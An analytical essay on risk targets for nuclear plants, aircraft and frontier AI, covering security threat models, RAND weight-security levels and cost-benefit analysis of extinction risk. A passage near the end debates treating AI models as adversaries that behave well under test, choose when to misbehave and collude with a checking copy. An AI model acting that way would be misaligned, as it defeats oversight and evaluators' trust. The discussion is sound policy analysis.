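| A million users for one year | 1 billion users | 10,000 | 63 per cent |

A company could describe any of these as a 1 in 10,000 standard, yet the last allows 200 times as many expected catastrophes as the first.

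Each unit also misses part of the risk. If the target applies to releases, a developer can combine several updates into one, and a model used only internally doesn't count, although thieves could steal it. If the target applies to developers, a company with one weak model gets the same allowance as a company with ten powerful ones. Years of use are a better measure of misuse, because attackers get more opportunities the longer a model is available. But people can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely, so its allowance would keep growing. The risk of an accident during training depends on the number of training runs, however many people later use the model.

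The calculation also treats every release as equally dangerous and adds up the risks. More capable models may be more dangerous, so keeping each release at 1 in 10,000 would require safeguards to improve as fast as the models do. But a release can lower the total risk if it replaces a less secure model or helps people defend themselves. A limit on the whole industry's risk per calendar year would avoid most disputes about what counts as a unit, but someone would then have to divide that limit among developers.

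### Shared flaws

AI models are more like reactors on one site than reactors in different countries, because developers use similar training methods and data, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others. In the extreme case, a single flaw accounts for all the risk, and each year's 20 releases either all fail or all work. The chance of catastrophe over a decade then falls from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but 20 models fail at once. This would be better if one failing model were enough to cause the full catastrophe, and worse if society could contain one failing model but not 20. Some dangers might also arise only when several models interact, and testing each model separately could miss them.

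Developers may also share mistakes in their risk estimates. Suppose they all use the same method, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the method is badly wrong and each release really carries a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 200 releases is then about 10 per cent instead of 2 per cent, even though every release appeared to meet the target.

### Dividing a common budget

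A regulator could limit the total yearly risk to 1 in 10,000 and allow each of 20 releases 1 in 200,000. If another developer entered the market, everyone's share would have to shrink. If the regulator instead approved releases in order of application, the first few might use up the yearly limit by June, and a safer model submitted later would have to wait until January.

Governments have let companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, so that emissions are cut where it is cheapest to do so. This works because inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney. A risk of 1 in 200,000 is only an estimate, so if companies could trade risk allowances, one could free up part of its allowance to sell by making its calculation more optimistic.

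Dividing a budget among countries would be harder still. Even nuclear regulators have no world budget for core melts. The American proposals of 1981 considered American reactors, and the criteria in the OECD survey apply to individual plants in each country. A national budget for AI would not cover foreign models, whose effects could easily cross borders. A country that tightened its own budget would bear the burden alone while others shared the benefit, so each would have a reason to wait for the others to act. A treaty could change that, but governments would need a way to check one another's estimates.

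### Accidents that can happen only once

Budgets like the one for core melts assume that society survives each accident. The Forum could propose one accident like Three Mile Island every few decades because people would still be there to investigate, repair the other reactors and revise the target. A budget for AI accidents with large but recoverable losses could work the same way.

An irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, can happen at most once, so a target can't be set as an average interval between events or corrected afterwards. The relevant measure is the chance that the catastrophe never happens, which a constant yearly risk steadily reduces. Twenty releases a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe, give a yearly risk of about 0.2 per cent. The cumulative risk reaches 18 per cent over a century and passes 50 per cent after about 350 years.

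The total chance will stay low permanently only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk started at 0.2 per cent and fell by a tenth every year, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. With 20 releases a year, the allowance for each would have to fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000 within 22 years, and then continue falling.

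## Why does security regulation avoid probability targets for attackers?

Engineers can estimate how often pumps fail by counting failures, but they can't estimate the chance of an attack on a reactor this way, because attacks are very rare and attackers decide where to strike partly by looking at the defences. Security regulators therefore describe an attacker that each plant must be able to defeat. They do not usually limit how often attacks may happen or succeed.

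The American nuclear safety goals and the FAA's guidance on aircraft systems both leave out sabotage. In 1983, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission saw no way to measure the risk of sabotage, but said it still intended to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low.

When the NRC licensed a plant in Pennsylvania, it declined to estimate the risk of sabotage separately, arguing that such an estimate was beyond the state of the art. A local group, Limerick Ecology Action, challenged this exclusion. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (1989) let the refusal stand because the group had not produced enough evidence to support its claim, so the court did not have to find that the risk could never be estimated.

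### Describing the attacker

A design basis threat is a regulator's description of the attackers that a facility must be able to defeat. American nuclear rules have included such descriptions since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. NRC staff draft them using intelligence reports, and the commissioners approve them.

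*Purpose and scope*, section 73.1 of the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, is the public version. It describes well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to destroy. They may come in several groups through different entrances, with automatic weapons and explosives. An insider may give them information or join the attack. Plants must also defend against vehicle bombs on land and water, and against cyberattacks.

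The public text does not give the number of attackers or the possible size of the bombs. The NRC shares such details only with people who need them, since attackers who knew the number could bring more people. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the number is reasonable.

The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a similar approach to its member states. Under its guidance, a national authority assesses the threat with the help of intelligence agencies and decides which attackers operators must be able to stop. The state remains responsible for dealing with stronger attackers. American rules likewise excuse plant owners from defending against an attack by a foreign enemy.

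Section 73.55 sets out the duties that follow from the description. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which proposes to relax many of these duties, explains that a reactor site currently needs at least ten armed responders. Every member of every shift must take part in a mock attack each year. One team tries to reach and disable a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would lead to a severe accident, and the guards try to stop them. The NRC stages its own mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years.

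Mock attacks are better at revealing weaknesses than at measuring reliability. If guards won 20 exercises in a row, the chance of losing the next one could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure holds only if the exercises resemble a real attack, but guards know in advance when an exercise will take place.

### Assuming that the attack happens

Security engineers often write the risk as

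risk = P(attack) × (1 − P(defence works)) × consequence.

The defence works if guards reach the attackers in time and then defeat them. Suppose they arrive in time in 90 per cent of attacks and win 80 per cent of the fights that follow. The defence then works in 72 per cent of attacks and fails in 28 per cent. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the risk is 280 deaths multiplied by the probability of an attack.

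Analysts who do not know the probability of an attack often set it to 1. The result, 280 expected deaths per attack, is called conditional risk because it assumes that the attack takes place. This figure is enough to compare improvements at one plant. A better fence that raised the chance of arriving in time to 95 per cent would reduce it to 240, while training that raised the chance of winning to 90 per cent would reduce it to 190. If both cost the same, the owner should choose the training.

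Conditional risk can't show whether either improvement is worth its cost, because the benefit depends on how likely an attack is. It can also mislead a government dividing a budget among many sites. It sets the probability of attack to 1 for every site, so a remote warehouse that no terrorist would target can look as urgent as a famous landmark.

The NRC's March 2026 rule for new types of reactor has designers assume that the attackers in the design basis threat do attack, then work out whether they could cause a release above a reference dose of 25 rem (Code of Federal Regulations, *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026). If they could not, even with no guards, alarms or operators to stop them, the plant is exempt from the other requirements in that section of the Code. The exemption rewards designers for reducing the consequences of an attack instead of relying on more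 guards.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security set priorities for protecting infrastructure by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores how these terms depend on one another. For example, if one of two similar ports installs better scanners, attackers may switch to the other, whose risk then rises although nothing there has changed. A port's probability of attack therefore depends on defences elsewhere, unlike a pump's failure rate. Cox suggested that defenders predict the attackers' best response to each possible defence, then choose the one that leaves the defenders best off.

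Attackers may also respond to the risk estimate itself. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagined experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Attackers who know the ranking avoid the top two, because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they look too difficult. They choose the third, so the attacks that the experts thought most likely never happen. Other attackers might be unsure what would work and try whatever the experts rated most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would turn out to be accurate.

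Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare for one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or for both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000.

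| What the attackers can learn | Expected lives saved by defending only against B | Expected lives saved by preparing for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more, so they choose B | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work, so they switch to A if it won't | 540,000 | 576,000 |

The better defence depends on what the attackers can find out, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend listing the plausible answers and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case among them. They also note that better-informed attackers are sometimes less dangerous. If these attackers could learn in advance whether either plan would work, there would be a 28 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.4) that they would find neither would, and so not attack.

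In 2010 a National Research Council committee reviewed the US Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis methods and found that only those for natural disasters were good enough to support decisions. The same year, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of attack probabilities. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether the hazard is a terrorist or an earthquake, and that expected losses are a useful first indicator of risk.

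Defenders of attack probabilities add that every security budget implies one. For example, the NRC expects its 2026 proposal to save about $45 million to $52 million a year, partly by relaxing drug testing and other rules. If a successful attack would cost $100 billion, the savings outweigh the added risk only if the changes raise the yearly nationwide chance of such an attack by less than about 1 in 2,000. Officials who approve the proposal because it saves money are implicitly judging that the increase is smaller than that.

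This reply shows that governments need at least a rough range for the probability of attack when they set budgets, but not that they could use the probability as a limit. The owner of a plant cannot demonstrate that attacks will happen less than once in 10,000 years, and an inspector cannot check such a claim.

Some researchers have used past deaths to compare the risk of terrorism with a numeric limit. Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, quotes a study that calculated that deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. The study concluded that terrorism did not justify substantially higher spending. But existing defences may be part of the reason deaths were so low, and past deaths are a poor guide to rare attacks that could be much larger.

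### How a design basis threat can fail

Choosing a design basis threat still involves a judgement about likelihood. A regulator who requires guards to defeat six attackers instead of sixty has decided that an attack by sixty is too unlikely or would be too expensive to stop. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised its design basis threat. NRC staff had dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but the auditors thought the process made the changes look as though they were based on what the industry considered feasible.

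The description can also go out of date. In the 1990s it consisted of three attackers and one insider who supplied information but did not take part, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Officials had assumed that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists did not want to die. In September 2001, 19 hijackers who were willing to die attacked in four teams. In April 2003, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for a stronger threat, and it later put similar requirements into a general rule, *Design Basis Threat*.

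That rule did not cover attacks from the air, World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. In 2009 the NRC required plants to have procedures for responding to aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), but this is a weaker requirement than being able to defeat the attack. Meeting a design basis threat also doesn't show how a plant would fare against a slightly stronger attack, since guards who can stop six attackers might also stop a seventh, or their defence might collapse.

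Regulators can also weaken protection without changing the attackers that plants must defend against. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) 2026 proposal keeps the threat defined in section 73.1 but would remove the minimum of ten armed responders. With the Commission's approval, owners could rely entirely on police or other responders from outside the plant. Each guard would have to join a full mock attack only once every three years. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past".

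Critics think the proposal's main purpose is to save plant owners money. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident. The doses support this objection. The proposal would replace the duty to prevent core damage with the 25-rem test, but nobody outside the plant at Three Mile Island is thought to have received more than about 0.1 rem. The NRC replies that existing reactors would meet the new test by continuing to prevent core damage.

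### Misuse and theft of AI models

Frontier AI developers face two main kinds of attackers. Some misuse a model, for example by tricking it into helping with a weapon. Others try to steal its weights, the numbers produced by training, which would let them run the model without the developer's safeguards.

For theft, the nearest equivalent to a design basis threat is a scale that RAND, a research organisation, proposed in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop.

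| Security level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

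Like a design basis threat, these levels describe the attackers without estimating how often they will attack. But they form a public scale, so a developer can move up a level as its models become more dangerous. The NRC decides which attackers a reactor owner must defeat, whereas AI developers have largely chosen their own level. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for some models in May 2025, for instance, did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. A reactor owner can reasonably leave such attackers out if the government has agreed to deal with them, but a developer that does so without such an agreement has accepted the risk.

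Attacker levels based on staff and money may also go out of date quickly. If AI tools let one person do work that used to take ten experts, an attacker with a level 2 budget could mount a level 3 operation. Regulators would have to revise the level descriptions as tools improve, or test defences against attackers who have the latest tools.

Attempts to misuse an AI model are frequent, unlike attacks on reactors. Suppose 1,000 people a year seek dangerous help from a model and its safeguards stop 99 per cent of them. About ten would succeed if each worked alone. But if one published a working method, most of the others could copy it until the developer fixed the weakness. A success rate measured before publication would then be far too low, and attackers would have a reason to look for methods the developer had not tested.

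Developers can instead write a conditional standard. For example, they might require that someone without specialist training get no useful help with a biological weapon after 100 hours of trying. Testers can play that person, much as mock attackers test a reactor's guards. The standard has the same weakness as a design basis threat, because someone has to choose 100 hours rather than 1,000 and decide what to do about more persistent or skilled attackers.

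A conditional standard is also not enough to decide whether to release a model, because expected harm depends on how many people try to misuse it. Developers can count the clumsy attempts that their safeguards block, but skilled groups are rarer and may look like ordinary customers. These groups may also switch to another company's model if one becomes too hard to misuse, so a fall in misuse of one model can overstate the fall in total risk.

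It is less clear whether to treat a model that acts against its developer's intentions as a faulty component or as an adversary. On the first view, the model's training went wrong, and the developer should measure how often it misbehaves, look for the cause and add backups, as engineers do with other equipment. Supporters of the second view argue that a capable model may choose when to misbehave, and may behave well when it recognises a test. A low failure rate in testing would then be weak evidence of safety, and a second copy of the model might help the first instead of checking it. They conclude that developers should assume the model is trying to defeat their safeguards and find out whether it can. Supporters of the first view object that this attributes aims to a model that may have none, and could divert effort from ordinary errors that do more harm. Developers can use both approaches,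 measuring failure rates for ordinary errors and assuming an adversary where a single success could be catastrophic.

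## Does cost-benefit analysis work when everyone could die?

Cost-benefit analysis can put a price on a small cut in the risk of human extinction, because such a cut changes each person's chance of dying only slightly. It helps much less in deciding whether to take a large risk. Its prices come from what people pay to avoid small dangers, and scaling them up to large dangers soon gives sums that nobody could pay.

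### What regulators pay for safety

The NRC prices a safety measure by the radiation dose it averts, in person-rem. The trial policy of 1983 valued each person-rem at $1,000. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* now gives $7,300 in 2025 dollars, which is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer:

$12.6 million × 0.00058 ≈ $7,300.

Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would expose the public to 5 million person-rem. A filter that halved the dose would avert 250 person-rem a year on average, so it would be worth about $1.8 million a year.

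Inflation alone would have raised the 1983 figure to about $3,200. The 1983 figure also had to cover damage to property outside the plant. In 1995 the NRC limited the factor to health effects, raised it to $2,000 and began discounting future benefits. In its next revision, the NRC (2022) set the factor at $5,200 and advised staff on when to use a higher value for rare accidents that give some people large doses.

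Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that in July the NRC proposed dropping the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. Companies could instead argue that further protection costs too much. The American Institute of Physics notes that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold, so that number may soon help decide when companies can stop reducing doses.

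The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life for road, rail and air safety at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices. The value was $9.1 million in 2012 and $13.2 million in 2023.

### From small risks to large ones

At $13 million per life, removing a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death is worth $1,300 per person a year, which many people could afford. Removing a 1 in 100 yearly risk would be worth $130,000 a year, more than most people earn. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) does the same calculation with $10 million per life and gets $100,000 for a 1 per cent risk, which is more than American output per person, about $85,000 a year.

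Nobody has observed people making such payments. The wage studies behind these values cover yearly risks of around 1 in 100,000. Multiplying their results by 1,000 assumes people would pay for the thousandth reduction as readily as for the first, but each payment leaves them poorer and makes the next dollar harder to give up.

A formula from an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how quickly the multiplication goes wrong. One version scores a year of life at 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and scores death at zero. An average American therefore scores 6. Someone who faces a single risk p of dying now would give up a share x of consumption for the rest of their life to remove it, where

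7 − 1/(1 − x) = 6(1 − p), so x = 6p/(1 + 6p).

| Risk removed | Share of consumption, by multiplying up | Share of consumption, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 per cent | 0.06 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 6 per cent | 5.7 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 60 per cent | 37.5 per cent |
| 1 in 2 | 300 per cent | 75 per cent |

Multiplying up what people would pay to avoid a small risk therefore works tolerably for a single 1 per cent risk if they can spread the payment over a lifetime, but it fails badly for a 50 per cent risk.

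The calculation changes again if people are asked to accept a new risk in return for money. By the same formula, a person would want 6.5 per cent more consumption for life to accept a 1 per cent risk, and three times their present consumption to accept a 10 per cent risk. Above one in seven, no amount would be enough, because the score can never exceed 7 however rich they are. For the small risks that regulators usually handle, the two calculations give nearly the same figure. For large risks, the higher figure is the relevant one, because a company that builds a dangerous technology is asking people to accept a risk.

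### What individual payments leave out

Adding up individual payments does not account for whether people die together. A 10 per cent chance of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of humanity give each person the same chance of dying, so the method treats them as equally bad. Jones acknowledges that his model does this and that many people would judge the two differently. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history.

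Surveys of what people would pay for their own safety are unlikely to detect this. In a study for HSE, *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (2007), Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues asked 78 people to choose between risks of dying in different kinds of accident. Participants dreaded some causes of death much more than others, but the researchers still recommended a single value for all of them, because the most dreaded accidents tended to be rare. According to a review in the same volume, the scale of an accident may matter to people as citizens even if it matters little to them as passengers thinking of their own safety.

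Future generations pose a different problem, since they can't pay for anything. An analyst who includes them has to decide how much their lives count, which depends largely on the discount rate. At 1 per cent a year, an endless future with a constant population counts for as much as 100 years of undiscounted life, and at 3 per cent for about 33. With no discounting, a million years count as a million. The choice of rate can therefore affect the result more than any plausible dispute about the probability of extinction. Discounting money makes sense because a dollar invested today will grow, but it is much less clear that this makes a death in 2126 less bad than one today.

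Cost-benefit analysis also relies on the idea that those who gain from a project could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Governments often don't pay this compensation, but they could. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Lawsuits and insurance, which make companies pay for smaller accidents, would fail for the same reason. Any compensation would have to be paid beforehand, and the formula above suggests that no amount would be enough if the risk were large enough.

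### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes the expected loss has no upper limit, so standard cost-benefit analysis would justify paying almost anything to prevent them. He called this result the "dismal theorem", and his main example was climate change.

The theorem holds only if uncertainty is fat-tailed, which means that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Weitzman thought ignorance was enough to produce this, because scientists with few observations can't be sure how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for that doubt makes extremes more likely. The theorem also requires that the harm from losing a dollar grow without limit as people approach destitution.

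In a simplified version, suppose the harm is inversely proportional to the consumption people have left. A collapse to a tenth of today's level has a harm of 10 and a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it adds 0.001 to the expected harm. A collapse to a hundredth has a harm of 100, and if it is ten times less likely, it also adds 0.001. If this pattern continues forever, with each collapse ten times deeper and ten times less likely than the one before, the total is infinite. If each collapse were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the additions would shrink and the total would be about 0.0011.

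William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that the theorem holds only under very limited conditions. The expected loss is finite if the tail is thinner, or if the harm from losing a dollar stops growing at some point. Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to assume that this harm grows without limit, since society would then give up nearly everything to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin. Governments don't treat asteroids this way. Weitzman accepted that real losses have a limit, but answered that the result then depends on where the economist sets it. This is a serious difficulty because no data can show how bad the worst outcome would be.

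The theorem does not apply to extinction in Jones's formula. Death scores zero, so a person who dies loses at most 6 for each remaining year of life, and the expected loss is finite. Extreme poverty scores below zero, so the formula treats it as worse than death. The expected loss becomes infinite again only if the analyst counts an endless series of future generations without discounting them.

### Several catastrophes at once

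In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that even when every loss is finite, projects to prevent different catastrophes can't be judged separately, because paying for each leaves society poorer when it considers the next.

They convert the benefit of each project into a number B and its cost into a number K. Society should choose the set of projects with the highest score, where the benefits add and the costs multiply:

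score = (1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ product of the (1 + K)s.

Suppose there are five possible catastrophes. Society would give up 20 per cent of its consumption to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 15 per cent, so averting any one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a common assumption about risk aversion, B is 0.25 and K is about 0.176, and the scores are as follows.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
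|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 1.06 |
| Two | 1.08 |
| Three | 1.07 |
| All five | 0.998 |

Society should avert two of the five catastrophes. Averting all five would be slightly worse than doing nothing, because it would use up more than half of all consumption. The interaction between projects is negligible when they are cheap, so a ministry can still assess a crash barrier separately. It matters when someone proposes spending several per cent of national income on AI, pandemics or nuclear war without considering the other two.

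### Trading growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth. In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up". In the model, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about 6 times a year's consumption.

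How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, people have to become 55 times richer before a year of life is worth 10 times their annual consumption. Society would use the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead follows the formula 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, then consumption only has to rise by 57 per cent. Society would stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 5 times annual consumption. Americans have already passed that level, so society should not start using the AI.

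A richer model treats AI as a single gamble. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| What AI brings if humanity survives | Near-logarithmic wellbeing | Risk aversion of 2 (as in 7 − 1/c) | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 per cent a year | 35 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
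| Growth of 10 per cent a year and half the death rate | 57 per cent | 29 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

With higher risk aversion, even unlimited wealth adds little to wellbeing, because wellbeing has an upper limit. Longer lives add much more. In the model, people live 200 years instead of 100, and those extra years count directly against the years that would be lost to extinction.

Giving the future more weight can then raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the case of unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI did not extend life, but rose from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halved the death rate. Few people who care about the distant future would accept a 91 per cent chance of losing it, so this result is better evidence against adding up years of life in this way than for taking the gamble. Jones acknowledges that the models also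 leave out the option of waiting until researchers have made AI safer.

### How much to spend on prevention

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that society will build AI anyway and estimates how much it should spend on reducing the danger. He starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in the face of a death rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he doubts that this amount was optimal. In the main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of output every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimal spending to 29.5 per cent.

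Jones then drew the assumptions at random 10 million times. The answer averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

The paper's inputs don't seem to support figures this high. Average American consumption is about $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years costs $88,000 per person. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. With all ten years' costs included, the first dollar spent would return about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend in the main case would be nothing. Valuing one future generation would raise the best amount to about 5 per cent of output. The original 15.8 per cent would be right if the risk of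 extinction were 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

The case for large spending therefore depends more on the size of the risk than the paper suggests. Some researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or higher, but nobody has measured it, or how much of it a given sum would remove. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe can justify large investments in AI safety, and that in some cases it would be better not to build the technology at all.

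In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid most of the difficulty of valuing large risks by valuing small reductions in them. Using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, they estimate a 17 per cent chance that AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war will kill at least 5 billion people within a century. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85 per cent a decade. Each American would then have roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

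A programme that removed a hundredth of this danger would reduce each person's risk by 1 in 10,000, which is within the range where the value of a statistical life is reasonably reliable. At $14.2 million per life, that reduction would be worth about $480 billion for 340 million Americans. This figure excludes people outside the United States and people not yet born. The argument's weak points are that Ord's estimates are informed guesses and that it is hard to know whether a programme has removed a hundredth of the danger or none of it.

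Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on future generations, which they say "overshoots". If trillions of future lives depend on human survival, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. But people can think extinction is especially bad without counting trillions of lives, perhaps because it would end everything earlier generations worked for. Cost-benefit analysis includes that concern only if people are willing to pay to reduce the risk of extinction.

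The trouble returns when the calculation is extended to the whole world. The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. At the American value per life, this is worth about $115 trillion, close to the world economy's annual output. Most people are much poorer than Americans and could not pay at that rate. Adjusting the value to local incomes gives a more realistic total, but it counts a poor person's death as a smaller loss.

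### Rules that avoid the sum

A fixed cap would forbid any activity with more than, say, a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of causing extinction, whatever its benefits. Nobody would have to put a monetary value on humanity's survival, but someone would still have to choose the number and check that a developer met it. A cap on one activity can also increase the total risk. Suppose pandemics carry a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of extinction, and an AI system would halve that risk but add a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of its own. The cap would forbid the system, although using it would reduce the total risk by 40 per cent.

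The precautionary principle comes in several strengths. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage, which is compatible with cost-benefit analysis. A stricter version would ban a technology until its developers had proved it safe, but no test could rule out very small probabilities of harm. Critics add that a ban would also harm people, such as those who die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Supporters can reply that a society that waits can still change its mind later, which is impossible after extinction. This is a strong argument for delay if research is likely to reduce the risk in the meantime, but a weaker one otherwise.

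Others object to adding up gains and losses at all, because they think each person has a right not to have others impose a risk of death on them, and a company can't override that right by making other people rich. This explains why it seems wrong to gamble with the lives of people who would gain little and had no say. But every driver imposes some risk on pedestrians, so the right needs either a threshold, which would again be a cap on risk, or an exception for risks that people impose on one another for mutual benefit. Eight billion people can't each give consent, and a government can at most consent for its own citizens.

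These rules also have to deal with tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Suppose that 10 million billion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction would then save 10 million lives on average, and an official who maximised expected lives would choose it over saving a million people today for certain. Under that rule, anyone who could describe a slightly possible way for the world to end would have a claim on the whole budget. Strict precaution is even more vulnerable to this problem, because it calls for action whenever disaster is possible, however unlikely.

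Counting only people alive today reduces the same benefit to about eight lives, but gives future people no weight. Capping how bad any outcome can be also prevents small probabilities from dominating the analysis, but it treats all catastrophes beyond the cap as equally bad. A cap also leaves out the one-in-a-billion danger altogether, so like any de minimis threshold it can miss many small dangers that add up to a large one.

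## Where does the analogy with frontier AI hold, and where does it fail?

Nuclear regulators set a goal before they had good accident data, so AI regulators could reasonably do the same. The precedent gives much less support to a binding limit, because engineers check a reactor or an aircraft against its target by combining the failure rates of known parts, and nobody can yet break a frontier model down that way.

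### Who sets the target and who checks it

| Field | Who sets the target | Who checks it | Supporting data | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | The NRC | The operator calculates; the NRC reviews and inspects | Failure rates of parts; about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide | A goal or benchmark, not a legal limit |
| Airliners | The FAA and its European counterpart | The manufacturer calculates; the regulator approves the design | Failure rates of parts; tens of millions of flight hours a year | The verbal standard is binding; the number is guidance |
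| US chemical plants | Usually the company | Mainly the company | Failure rates of parts, often from standard tables | The law requires a hazard analysis but no number |
| European railways | The European Commission | The company and an independent assessor | Failure rates of electronic parts | Part of a regulation, but companies may use another method |
| Frontier AI | Developers set capability thresholds; there is no agreed limit on probability | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | Capability tests and incident reports | Mostly voluntary, with some duties under Californian and EU law |

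Behrens and Özcan, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, contrast government limits in other industries with self-governance in AI. They are right about licensing but oversimplify the numbers. They treat one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years as a limit that American operators must show they meet, but it is only a benchmark. American chemical companies also set their own tolerable accident frequencies, much as AI developers set their own thresholds. But because the chemical companies' thresholds are frequencies, outsiders can compare them with a public criterion.

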